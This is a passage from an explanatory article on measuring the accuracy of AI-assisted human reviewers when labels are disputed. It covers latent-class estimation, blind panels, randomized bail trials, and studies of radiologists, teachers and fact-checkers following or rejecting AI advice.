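| True accuracy of each | 80% | 80% |
| Hui-Walter estimate for each | 80% | 91% |
| Estimated share of violations in stream B | 10% | 21% |

The evaluator would report that AI help had raised the moderator's accuracy by 11 points, even though the help had no effect. The AI would also seem to have improved, and violations in stream B would seem twice as common as they are.

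Dawid and Skene's method fails in a similar way. Suppose three reviewers judge stream A: an AI, a moderator who switches to the AI's answer in half of the cases where they disagree, and a moderator who never sees the AI's answers. All three are right 80% of the time, but the method would estimate the accuracy of the AI and the copier at 91%, and that of the independent moderator at 72%. It would then give the independent moderator's vote too little weight when inferring the labels.

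One way to get answers that aren't copied from the AI is to ask each person for an answer before showing them the AI's. The evaluator can then score each person's final decision against labels inferred only from other people's first answers. These first answers may still share errors because everyone is looking at the same misleading post.

### Panels that judge blind

Evaluators can also have a new panel set the labels. Its members see the post or scan, but not the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision, and they don't know whether that reviewer had AI help. Each records an answer before any discussion. Hiding the AI's output prevents incorporation bias. Hiding the first decision keeps panel members who tend to confirm colleagues' decisions from copying the first reviewer's mistakes into the key.

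If each panel member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time on a panel of three and 94% on a panel of five. Shared errors limit this improvement. Suppose each member is still right 80% of the time, but all of them get the same 10% of cases wrong and their other errors are independent. Then the majority on a panel of five is right only 89% of the time, and a panel of any size can't do better than 90%.

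Some studies save money by asking two experts and calling in a third only when they disagree. When the third expert breaks the tie, evaluators should record the two-to-one vote and not treat the label as settled. Panels can be unreliable even when blinded. The blind panel that relabelled Baltay and colleagues' knee X-rays agreed only slightly before discussion.

Blind panels work best for policy violations, where the rule's owners make the final decision, and less well for facts such as a person's age.

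### Scoring against the spread of expert opinion

A majority vote gives the same label to a post that all five experts consider a violation and to one that only three of them do. An evaluator who keeps the vote counts can judge what score a reviewer could realistically achieve.

In Elangovan and colleagues' model, a new expert agrees with the majority as often as the existing experts do. If 60% of the panel chose the majority answer in every case, an equally skilled expert should score about 60%. On 100 such cases, the chance that this expert scores 80% or more is roughly one in 60,000. If 90% of the panel chose the majority answer in every case, the chance is 99%. So an accuracy of 65% could be poor or as good as anyone could expect, depending on how much the panel agreed.

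The researchers recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. On their chest X-rays, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66 for detecting an enlarged heart, almost the same as the 0.68 of the radiologists being tested. On the 162 images where the panel was unanimous, Gemini 3's F1 was 0.35 and the radiologists' was 0.70. But only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could have produced much of the gap. The gap in accuracy was seven points.

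Another problem with using only unanimous cases is that they are probably the easiest ones, so the results could miss an AI's benefit on difficult images. Unanimous cases are better for finding out whether the AI causes mistakes that people would not otherwise make.

Evaluators can also check whether a new reviewer agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this comparison in a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators (people who label data). The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases.

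The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person with the AI. Suppose four annotators remain, and three of them call a post a violation. If the AI also calls it a violation, it matches 75% of them. If the person left out called it permitted, that person matches 25%, and the AI wins the case. A tie counts as a win for both. After doing this for every case, the evaluator has the share of cases the AI won or tied (ρ_AI) and the share the person won or tied (ρ_H). The AI beats that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that:

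ρ_AI > ρ_H − ε

The allowance ε is included because AI labels are cheaper. The evaluator repeats the comparison for every annotator, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the AI if it beats at least half of them. Because of the allowance, an AI can pass without being better than the people. If ε is 0.1, an AI that wins or ties in 80% of cases can count as beating a person who wins or ties in 85%, given enough data.

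Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed their test with some form of prompting. The test works best when the same people label every case. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws panels of human labels, replaces one label in each with the AI's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than an acceptable amount. Language models passed in about half of its real-world tests, and the results depended mainly on the task.

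Both tests were designed for AI-alone labelling, but an evaluator could use them to test an AI-assisted reviewer instead. The comparison annotators would then have to work without the AI. Otherwise, the reviewer could match them only because they had all copied the AI's answers.

If experts share a mistake, reviewers who make the same mistake get higher marks on all of these scores. Passing the test therefore means the AI could replace a member of this particular panel, and an AI might fail because it is worse than the panel or because it is better. This may be acceptable for a company that defines violations by what its trained reviewers decide, but when the question is whether a patient has a tumour or when someone was born, agreement with experts is only indirect evidence of being right.

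### Randomising whether the reviewer sees the AI

Later events sometimes reveal whether a decision was right. When they do, an evaluator can randomly choose which cases a reviewer sees with AI help and compare the outcomes of the two groups. No expert has to label the cases, but a decision may prevent the event that would have shown whether it was right.

Bail decisions are an example of the selective labels problem. If a judge releases someone, the court can later see whether that person was arrested again. If the judge requires a cash payment first, nobody can know what the person would have done if released without that condition. This is worse than ordinary selective verification because, even with more money, an evaluator can't go back and check the missing cases.

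*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial can still measure the difference AI makes. It counts releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime as a false negative, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one as a false positive. Trials record the false negatives but not the false positives. However, because the trial assigns cases at random, the groups with and without AI should contain about the same share of people who would not commit a crime if released. Each of these people is either released, which is recorded as a correct release, or required to pay bail unnecessarily. If the groups are the same size and one has 20 fewer correct releases, it should have about 20 more unnecessary bail decisions.

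With invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge sees the AI's recommendation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 580 | −20 |
| Released, new crime (false negative) | 150 | 120 | −30 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 300 | +50 |
| Unnecessary cash bail (false positive) | unknown | unknown | +20 |

The AI prevented 30 missed crimes and caused 20 unnecessary bail decisions, so the error rate fell by one percentage point, although nobody knows the rate in either group. But if an unnecessary bail decision is one and a half times as bad as a missed crime, the gain and the loss cancel out.

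The same reasoning applies to the earlier invented moderation example, where people alone removed 60 violating posts and people with AI removed 80. If the platform had assigned comparable posts to the two groups at random, experts would have needed to check only the removed posts. Both groups would have received about the same number of violating posts, so the assisted reviewers would have missed about 20 fewer.

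Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

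Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases. It did not significantly change the error rate, the rate of unnecessary bail, or the rate of releases followed by a new crime. The judge required cash bail in 26% of cases with the recommendation and 25% without it. These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

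The method assumes that the recommendation affects what people do only through the judge's decision, so the person arrested must not know whether the judge saw it. It also assumes that seeing the recommendation in one case does not change how the judge decides the next. That second assumption could fail in moderation, where someone who sees AI explanations on half of the posts may learn from them and judge the other half differently. The framework also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime if released, even if paying bail would not have stopped them.

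### Bounds when outcomes are missing

The trial had no group in which the tool's recommendation alone decided the case, so its data can provide only a range for how the tool would have performed without a judge. The ends of that range are called bounds.

In 943 cases, the judge decided without seeing the tool's recommendation. The decision matched the recommendation in 659 of them, so replacing the judge with the tool would have changed nothing there. In another 195, the tool recommended cash bail but the judge released the person, so later records show which of them was right. In the remaining 89, the judge required cash bail but the tool recommended release, and nobody knows whether those people would have committed a crime if released. If all 89 would have, the judge was right every time, and if none would have, the tool was. Between these extremes, the difference between the judge's and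 the tool's error counts changes by 178, or 19 percentage points of the 943 cases.

In the other half of the trial, the judge could see the recommendation and required cash bail contrary to it in only 7.4% of cases, compared with 9.4% when the judge could not see it, so fewer outcomes were missing. Because the two groups are comparable, researchers can use the extra outcomes for both, which narrows the range to at most about 15 points.

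Even a wide range can be enough to answer some questions. Suppose 140 of the 195 people whom the judge released against the recommendation stayed out of trouble. The tool would have required bail from all 140 unnecessarily. Even if all 89 of the judge's harsher decisions were unnecessary, the tool would have made at least 51 more such mistakes than the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have produced substantially more unnecessary bail decisions. They could conclude that the judge was better overall only if an unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that, the range of estimates allowed for either being better, and the tool was not clearly better at any weighting they tried. In a 2024 version of the paper, they also examined violent crime alone and found that the tool made significantly more errors than the judge, even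 when both kinds of mistake counted equally.

Researchers can use the same data to evaluate an AI that was not part of the trial if they can get its answer for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and found that it too would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

### Known answers and small trusted samples

Evaluators can also mix cases with known answers, called seeded cases, into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which they are. An age-assessment service could include photographs of people with reliable birth records, and a hospital could include old scans of patients whose later biopsies settled the diagnosis. Evaluators can then show a deliberately wrong AI answer on a seeded case and see whether reviewers follow it, which is hard to do safely with real decisions.

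Seeded cases must resemble the rest of the queue, and reviewers must not recognise them. The first condition is hard to meet when answers are disputed, because a case usually has a known answer only if it was easy to settle or if better evidence was available. A moderator who gets every obvious threat right may still be unreliable on figurative ones. An evaluator also needs about 900 seeded decisions in each group to reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 85% accuracy.

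If good labels are expensive, evaluators can collect them for a small random sample and use that sample to correct for errors in a larger, cheaper set. Calderon and colleagues cite several statistical papers that correct results based on AI labels in this general way. In the previous section's invented example, the answer key shared the assisted team's mistakes, and people alone scored 74% against it while the team scored 86%. Suppose experts carefully relabel a random 500 cases for each group and find that, on those cases, the original key made the score for people alone six points too low and the team's score eight points too high. Applying these corrections to the full results gives 80% for people alone and 78% for the team, so the apparent gain of 12 points becomes a loss of two.

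The evaluator could use only the 500 good labels, but the estimate of the team's accuracy would be less precise. Adding 10,000 other cases with cheap labels, and correcting for the errors in those labels, makes the estimate about as precise as one from 860 good labels. The gain is larger when the cheap labels are usually right, because there is less to correct. However, the 500 cases must be a random sample, and the correction will not remove any mistakes that the experts share with the cheap labels.

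| Method | Key assumption | Disputed answers it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | Given the truth, reviewers err independently | Facts that several people can judge separately |
| Hui-Walter | Independent errors, and the same error rates in two populations | Facts with two unrelated kinds of evidence, such as a scan and a blood test |
| Blind panel | The experts do not share a mistake | Policy violations |
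| Results by level of expert agreement | Agreement among experts indicates how certain the answer is | Policy violations, and claims on which the evidence conflicts |
| Alternative annotator test | Matching the experts is the goal | Policy violations |
| Randomised AI help with later outcomes | The AI affects outcomes only through the decision | Facts that emerge later, such as a cancer or a new crime |
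| Bounds | The same as for the randomised trial | Facts that some decisions hide permanently |
| Seeded cases | They resemble ordinary cases, and reviewers do not recognise them | Ages, diagnoses and statements for which good records exist |
| Small trusted sample | It is random, and its labels are right | Facts that are expensive to establish |

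## Experiments on whether reviewers follow wrong AI advice

A reviewer can err by accepting AI advice that is wrong or by rejecting advice that is right. Most experiments report only the combined result. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (0.53 to 0.74).

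In experiments where people were more accurate than the AI, the human-AI team beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the team beat people alone by 0.74 but trailed the AI by 0.54. Roughly speaking, people gained a bit more than half of the AI's advantage. A team falls short of the AI when people overrule correct advice more often than they catch errors.

Reviewing is a decision task, and the teams did worst on those, averaging −0.27. On tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, the average was 0.19, though that could have been chance. Results varied too much between experiments for these averages to predict what will happen in a particular hospital or moderation team.

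The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them could have used language models like today's. The same researchers' later review, which covers generative AI, found a similar average. In medicine, Sánchez (2026) examined nine studies closely in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Randomised trials had shown that doctors find more polyps and breast cancers with AI help. The evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors was weaker. One study found that wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI, but Sánchez rates this evidence as a "signal", meaning it comes from single studies or from designs that leave room for other explanations.

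### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks (Medical Xpress, 2023). Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

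When the AI's suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% in the least experienced group, 24.8% in the middle group and 45.5% in the most experienced. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists but was surprised by the effect on highly experienced ones, according to a press release quoted by TechTarget.

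Simulating the AI lets researchers decide where the errors fall. A real system might be wrong on only one or two of 40 mammograms, which is too few to measure how readers react. But the readers' overall accuracy depends on the error rate, which the researchers set at 30%. If the error rate didn't affect how the least experienced radiologists reacted to right and wrong suggestions, they would be right on 62% of mammograms when 30% of suggestions were wrong, and on 77% when 5% were wrong. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show whether they would do better or worse without AI.

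Readers may also follow wrong advice because they look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. They fixated on these images less often and for less time. Some may never have formed their own view to weigh against the AI's.

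In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. The readers read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with markings from a commercial AI product and once without, which gave a human-alone baseline. The researchers had picked the scans so that half contained a false alarm from the software.

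The false alarms mostly affected the three least experienced readers. Without the software, they were certain that the artery in question was clear in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. Three board-certified radiologists changed less. Their certain readings fell from 18 to 14, which could have been due to chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists were certain in 19 readings both with and without the software.

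Across all the scans, however, the software raised the nine readers' sensitivity from 88% to 97%, while their specificity stayed at 79%. Almost all of the gain came from the inexperienced readers, who had also followed the software's mistakes most often. They found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software.

The study was small, and two senior neuroradiologists provided the answer key. They agreed on every scan, but only one patient had undergone the more definitive test, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries. Kim and colleagues chose scans on which the software had raised true or false alarms, so the study provides little evidence about what readers do when the software misses an aneurysm. Two readers also said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Someone who orders an MRI for that reason defers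 to the AI without believing it, so better judgement about the image would not change the decision.

### Errors that nobody planted

A larger study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), used a real AI and the errors it naturally made. It collected screening mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had a breast cancer diagnosis in the regional registry within two years. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, shared the work of reading every mammogram twice and discussing any that either reader flagged. Six weeks later they repeated the process with a commercial AI.

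| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women cleared (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) |
| Radiologists with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 364 (96%) |

With the AI, the radiologists' results moved towards the AI's in both columns. They made 48 more correct decisions in total but found 23 fewer cancers, catching 16 that they had missed the first time and missing 39 that they had found. Compared with their first readings, the individual readers dropped 168 flags and added six. Two-thirds of the dropped flags were on healthy women.

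Automation bias is not the only possible explanation. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and a reader who flags freely will alarm many healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists had gradually realised how many cancers this collection contained and started flagging more, and that using the AI then moved them back towards the threshold for ordinary screening. They missed more cancers in this collection as a result, but the same shift might be welcome in ordinary screening. The order of the sessions could also explain some of the change, since the session with AI always came second.

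The AI in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) made far more mistakes. It had performed well on test images from the same collection as its training images, but was right on only 12 of 21 arm and hand examinations from an Australian hospital. Its feedback helped the 94 participating radiographers and students, except when it was wrong or when students looked at examinations that showed an injury or disease. The 43% error rate came from using a working model on new patients' examinations, rather than from the experimenters' design.

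### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that researchers are too quick to call people biased for trusting advice they had good reason to trust. The essay examines two experiments from 2022 by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and arranged the practice cases to match. In the first experiment, they then reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which left it 58% accurate. In the second, the AI was about 60% accurate, roughly the same as people working alone.

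Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI's. If the AI is 85% accurate, it will be right in 79% of their disagreements, so a worker with no other clue should defer to it. If the AI is really 60% accurate, it will be right in only half of them. A worker who defers is then acting sensibly on what the researchers said, but is no more likely to be right than if they had kept their own answer.

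Dratsch's radiologists had a similar reason to trust the suggestions, since the first ten were all correct. Someone who started with no idea how accurate the system was could reasonably estimate from those ten cases that it would be right 92% of the time. It was right in 70% of the cases that followed.

Judging people only on cases where the AI is wrong creates a further problem, because anyone who uses the advice will do worse on those cases than someone who ignores it. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of scans and an AI is right on 90%, with independent errors and nothing to indicate which is right about a given scan. Her best policy is to copy the AI every time, which makes her right on 90% of all scans but on none of those the AI gets wrong. An equally skilled colleague who ignored the AI would be right on 70% of both, and would look much better in an experiment that counted only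 responses to wrong advice.

Collins points out the same trade-off in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment. Whenever a change in procedure made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions, it also made them less likely to follow right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study more often, but that also doesn't settle the matter, because they should resist more when their own reading of a mammogram is better evidence.

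But a reviewer knows more than the AI's average accuracy. She can also see the case, which sometimes clearly contradicts the advice. Following the advice then means trusting the AI more than its reliability justifies, however good its record is. Misplaced trust can also harm patients even when it is reasonable. If a hospital buys an AI because it tested well, and the AI then fails on local patients, the staff are in much the same position as Rastogi's workers. The remedy depends on why the staff trusted the AI. If they relied on a misleading accuracy figure, they need a correct one more than a course on automation bias.

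### The same score from a colleague or an algorithm

One way to test whether people defer to advice when they shouldn't is to give them everything they need to find the right answer themselves. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10, with a checklist marking each of its five answers correct or incorrect. The exercise had either four correct answers, for a fair score of 8, or one, for a fair score of 2. The researchers told teachers at random that the 5 came from a colleague or from an algorithm, and asked what grade the work deserved.

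When the score was too low, teachers who thought it came from an algorithm ended up an average of 1.58 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.38 points for those who thought it came from a colleague, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for subject, county and teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score was too high, the label made no significant difference.

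The student's work, the checklist and the score were identical, so only the label can explain why teachers corrected the score less when it was attributed to AI. Teachers had the correct answers in front of them, so they had no need to trust either an algorithm or a colleague, though some may have thought algorithms mark more accurately. This makes the result better evidence of unwarranted deference than an experiment that misleads people about the AI's accuracy. The label's effect was small, however, and teachers corrected the harsh score too little whoever had supposedly given it.

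It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. But they asked about this belief after the grading, and teachers rated the human marker's ability higher in both versions. Most reviewers don't have a checklist of correct answers, and the researchers say that ambiguity and time pressure could make people rely on the AI more or exercise more independent judgement.

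### Comparing radiologists with the best use of what they knew

Where no checklist exists, researchers can compare people's actual accuracy with the accuracy they would have achieved by making the best possible use of their own judgement and the AI's output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 227 professional radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases from Stanford. The AI was a real model with no planted errors. Before they started, the radiologists saw its performance figures and 50 examples of its output.

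Participants read the X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the AI's estimated probability of each finding, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most saw each case once. However, 33 participants read each of their 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and another 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. These repeated readings show how a person's opinion of a case changes when they see the AI's estimate.

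The reference label came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York, who had the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was over 50%. Agarwal and colleagues say that this measures agreement with experts, not the truth. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition. The results held when the researchers left out cases on which the panel was uncertain, and when they replaced the panel with the other participants. Neither check would reveal a mistake that radiologists in general share.

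The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the panel. When radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own were about 18% closer to them, but on average no more accurate. Seeing the AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Clinical history, by contrast, brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's answer, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

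To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. It uses the logarithm of the odds, where odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before seeing it)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who used the information perfectly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI added to what she already knew. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 for the radiologists' own (d), so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. In the best-fitting version of the model, they also treated the AI's output as independent of their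 own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how these two habits together can make the same person rely too much on an uncertain AI estimate and too little on a confident one. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and a radiologist thinks it is 40% likely in this one. She then sees that the AI's estimate is 25%. Because that is well above the usual 10%, it looks like further evidence for the finding, and a reader with the estimated weights would go up to 48%. But if both estimates are based on the same faint shadow, the AI's is only a more cautious reading of it, and the best estimate is probably somewhere between 25% and 40%. If the AI's estimate had been 2%, she would have come down to 31%, although the right answer would be 11% if the two readings were independent.

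The researchers then measured how far the radiologists' results were from the panel's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared them with the best possible results. In one group of cases, the model predicted that treating the readings as independent would push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Seeing the AI's output in those cases increased the average distance by 0.042, while perfect use of the same information would have reduced it by 0.085. In the group where the model predicted that the AI would help, the distance fell by only 0.095 out of a possible 0.208.

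This comparison answers Collins's objection better than planted errors can. The best possible reader also accepts some of the AI's wrong answers, so the calculation doesn't penalise radiologists for every one they accept. Such a reader would never do worse on average after seeing the AI's estimate, but the radiologists did worse on a group of cases that the researchers could identify. This does not prove that the radiologists reasoned badly. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence incorrectly or combined it correctly but had a wrong idea of how the AI works. The radiologists had to guess how the AI's errors overlap with their own, which the best possible reader knows exactly.

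Radiologists who know how accurate they are seem to benefit more from AI advice. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the experiment using all 15 findings for which the AI gave estimates, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had concentrated on two broad ones. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. These are correlations, and the link with confidence was not statistically significant in several of the smaller subgroups that Martin checked.

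AI output may also distract radiologists from information the AI doesn't have. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, radiologists without AI benefited most from clinical history in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw the AI's predictions, this pattern reversed. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant interaction between AI and clinical history on average, but a loss that occurs mainly in the cases where history is most valuable might not show up in an average.

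### Rejecting advice that is right

Collins thinks that people more often trust AI too little than too much. For example, in a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, some participants could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts. Collins reanalysed the data and found that their changes made the forecasts less accurate. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. On these cases, the doctors could have scored much higher by accepting the model's answers.

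Telling reviewers to trust AI more, or less, would therefore fix one kind of mistake and encourage the other. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations, a popular alternative, nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well teams did. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a report on breast imaging, warns that an explanation can make a wrong suggestion more persuasive. Moehring suggests changing the AI itself. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, he argues that a slightly less accurate model could help people more if it used information they had not seen, because they could then treat its evidence as independent of their own.

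Another option is to stop showing people the advice. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how the radiologists behaved, it would be best in most cases to let either the AI or an unassisted radiologist decide. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly should see the AI's output much more often. In an editorial that RSNA (2025) summarises, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence" and also call for separate roles for AI and radiologists.

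Separating the roles requires knowing where people add something. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) tests for this by looking for groups of cases that the algorithms cannot tell apart but radiologists can. The researchers applied the test to eight X-ray models and 500 images. They regard the result as a minimum estimate of what radiologists can add, because the radiologists in their data had the image but no patient history.

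Experiments may misjudge how people behave at work, where AI errors are usually rarer. Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher at Wharton, argues in the same discussion as Moehring that employees have less reason to check an AI carefully as it improves, because they seldom find anything. On that reasoning, readers who met 12 errors in 40 mammograms had more reason to stay alert than a radiologist who meets one in several hundred. But real patients give doctors a stronger reason to be careful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), which studied an AI that hospitals use to look for blood clots in the lungs, concluded that radiologists actively judged its findings instead of passively accepting or rejecting them. How often they agreed with it changed over time and differed persistently between radiologists. Agreement doesn't show who was right, however, so some breast screening trials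 wait to see which women later develop cancer.

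## Fact-checking experiments with known answers

Researchers who study fact-checking can test review methods without waiting years for an outcome, because they can use statements that trained people have already checked. They can ask other people and an AI to judge these statements again, then score human-alone, AI-alone, assisted and routed review against the original verdicts. The results still depend on how good the first check was.

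### Sending doubtful sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at Google DeepMind. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Reviewers judged whether each sentence was accurate.

The AI reviewer was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, quote evidence, assess each claim and give a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence, and the researchers discarded those that broke formatting rules, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict among the remaining attempts as the AI's answer, and the share of those attempts that reached it as the AI's confidence. If 30 of 33 attempts agreed, its confidence was 91%.

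The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human reviewers were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the five or six people who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for this vote without explaining the difference.)

People did better than the AI where the AI was unsure, so the researchers set a confidence threshold. If more than 62% of the AI's attempts agreed, its verdict stood. Otherwise, the human vote decided. This rule sent 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%, so routed review achieved complementarity, with an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

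The gain comes from about 30 sentences, which is 1.6% of the total. It could not have been much larger with this threshold, because about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, and human votes could not correct those. Even perfect reviewers would have raised the overall score only to 93.5%.

### Evidence without a verdict

The team then tested whether AI help would make people better at judging the doubtful sentences. They divided raters into ten groups. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. One of the nine saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

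Showing raters the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy over working alone. The table compares raters who had this help with two other groups on the 280 sentences. It gives the accuracy of individual raters, and the 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
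|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was wrong on two in five of these sentences, compared with only one in eight in the full set. Routing removes the cases where the verdict is most useful, so a form of help that works well across all cases may fail on the ones people receive.

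Showing people the AI's verdict and a confidence score, without its reasoning, also made them significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. This is surprising because the scores on these sentences were low, which should have made raters more cautious. Raters also saw several notices that the AI could be mistaken. In a group that saw the reasoning and verdict, a bonus for accuracy equal to their hourly pay did not reduce the problem.

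The experiment does not establish why this happened. One plausible reason is that people can accept a verdict without reading the evidence, whereas with quotations they have to make the judgement themselves. Raters who saw only search results took the longest, and those who saw quotations also took much longer than those without help. The quotations may also have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why they did no harm on sentences the AI got wrong.

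Jain and colleagues describe the drop on those sentences as over-reliance, but, as in the experiments that Collins examined, the drop alone does not show that people used the advice badly. Overall accuracy is a fairer test, and on that measure the case for showing quotations is weaker than the table suggests. The group that saw only evidence was not significantly more accurate than the group that also saw the reasoning and verdict. It was more accurate than unaided raters (p = 0.023), but that was one of nine comparisons. If none of the nine forms of help had any effect, the chance of at least one result this strong could be as high as 20%.

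### Practice, the threshold and the labels

The researchers repeated the evidence-only version with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote, so they could measure what evidence would add to routed review. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using that vote raised the accuracy of routed review from 89.3% to 91.3%.

However, the two scores come partly from different people. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study. The evidence-only votes came later, and anyone from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher score.

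A third round suggests that it did. Raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience, were right on 82.7% of all sentences without help, up from 75.1%. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unaided individuals scored 74.1%, slightly more than people with evidence had scored in the earlier comparison. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%. Routed review still beat the AI alone, reaching 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw evidence, so evidence no longer added a clear benefit.

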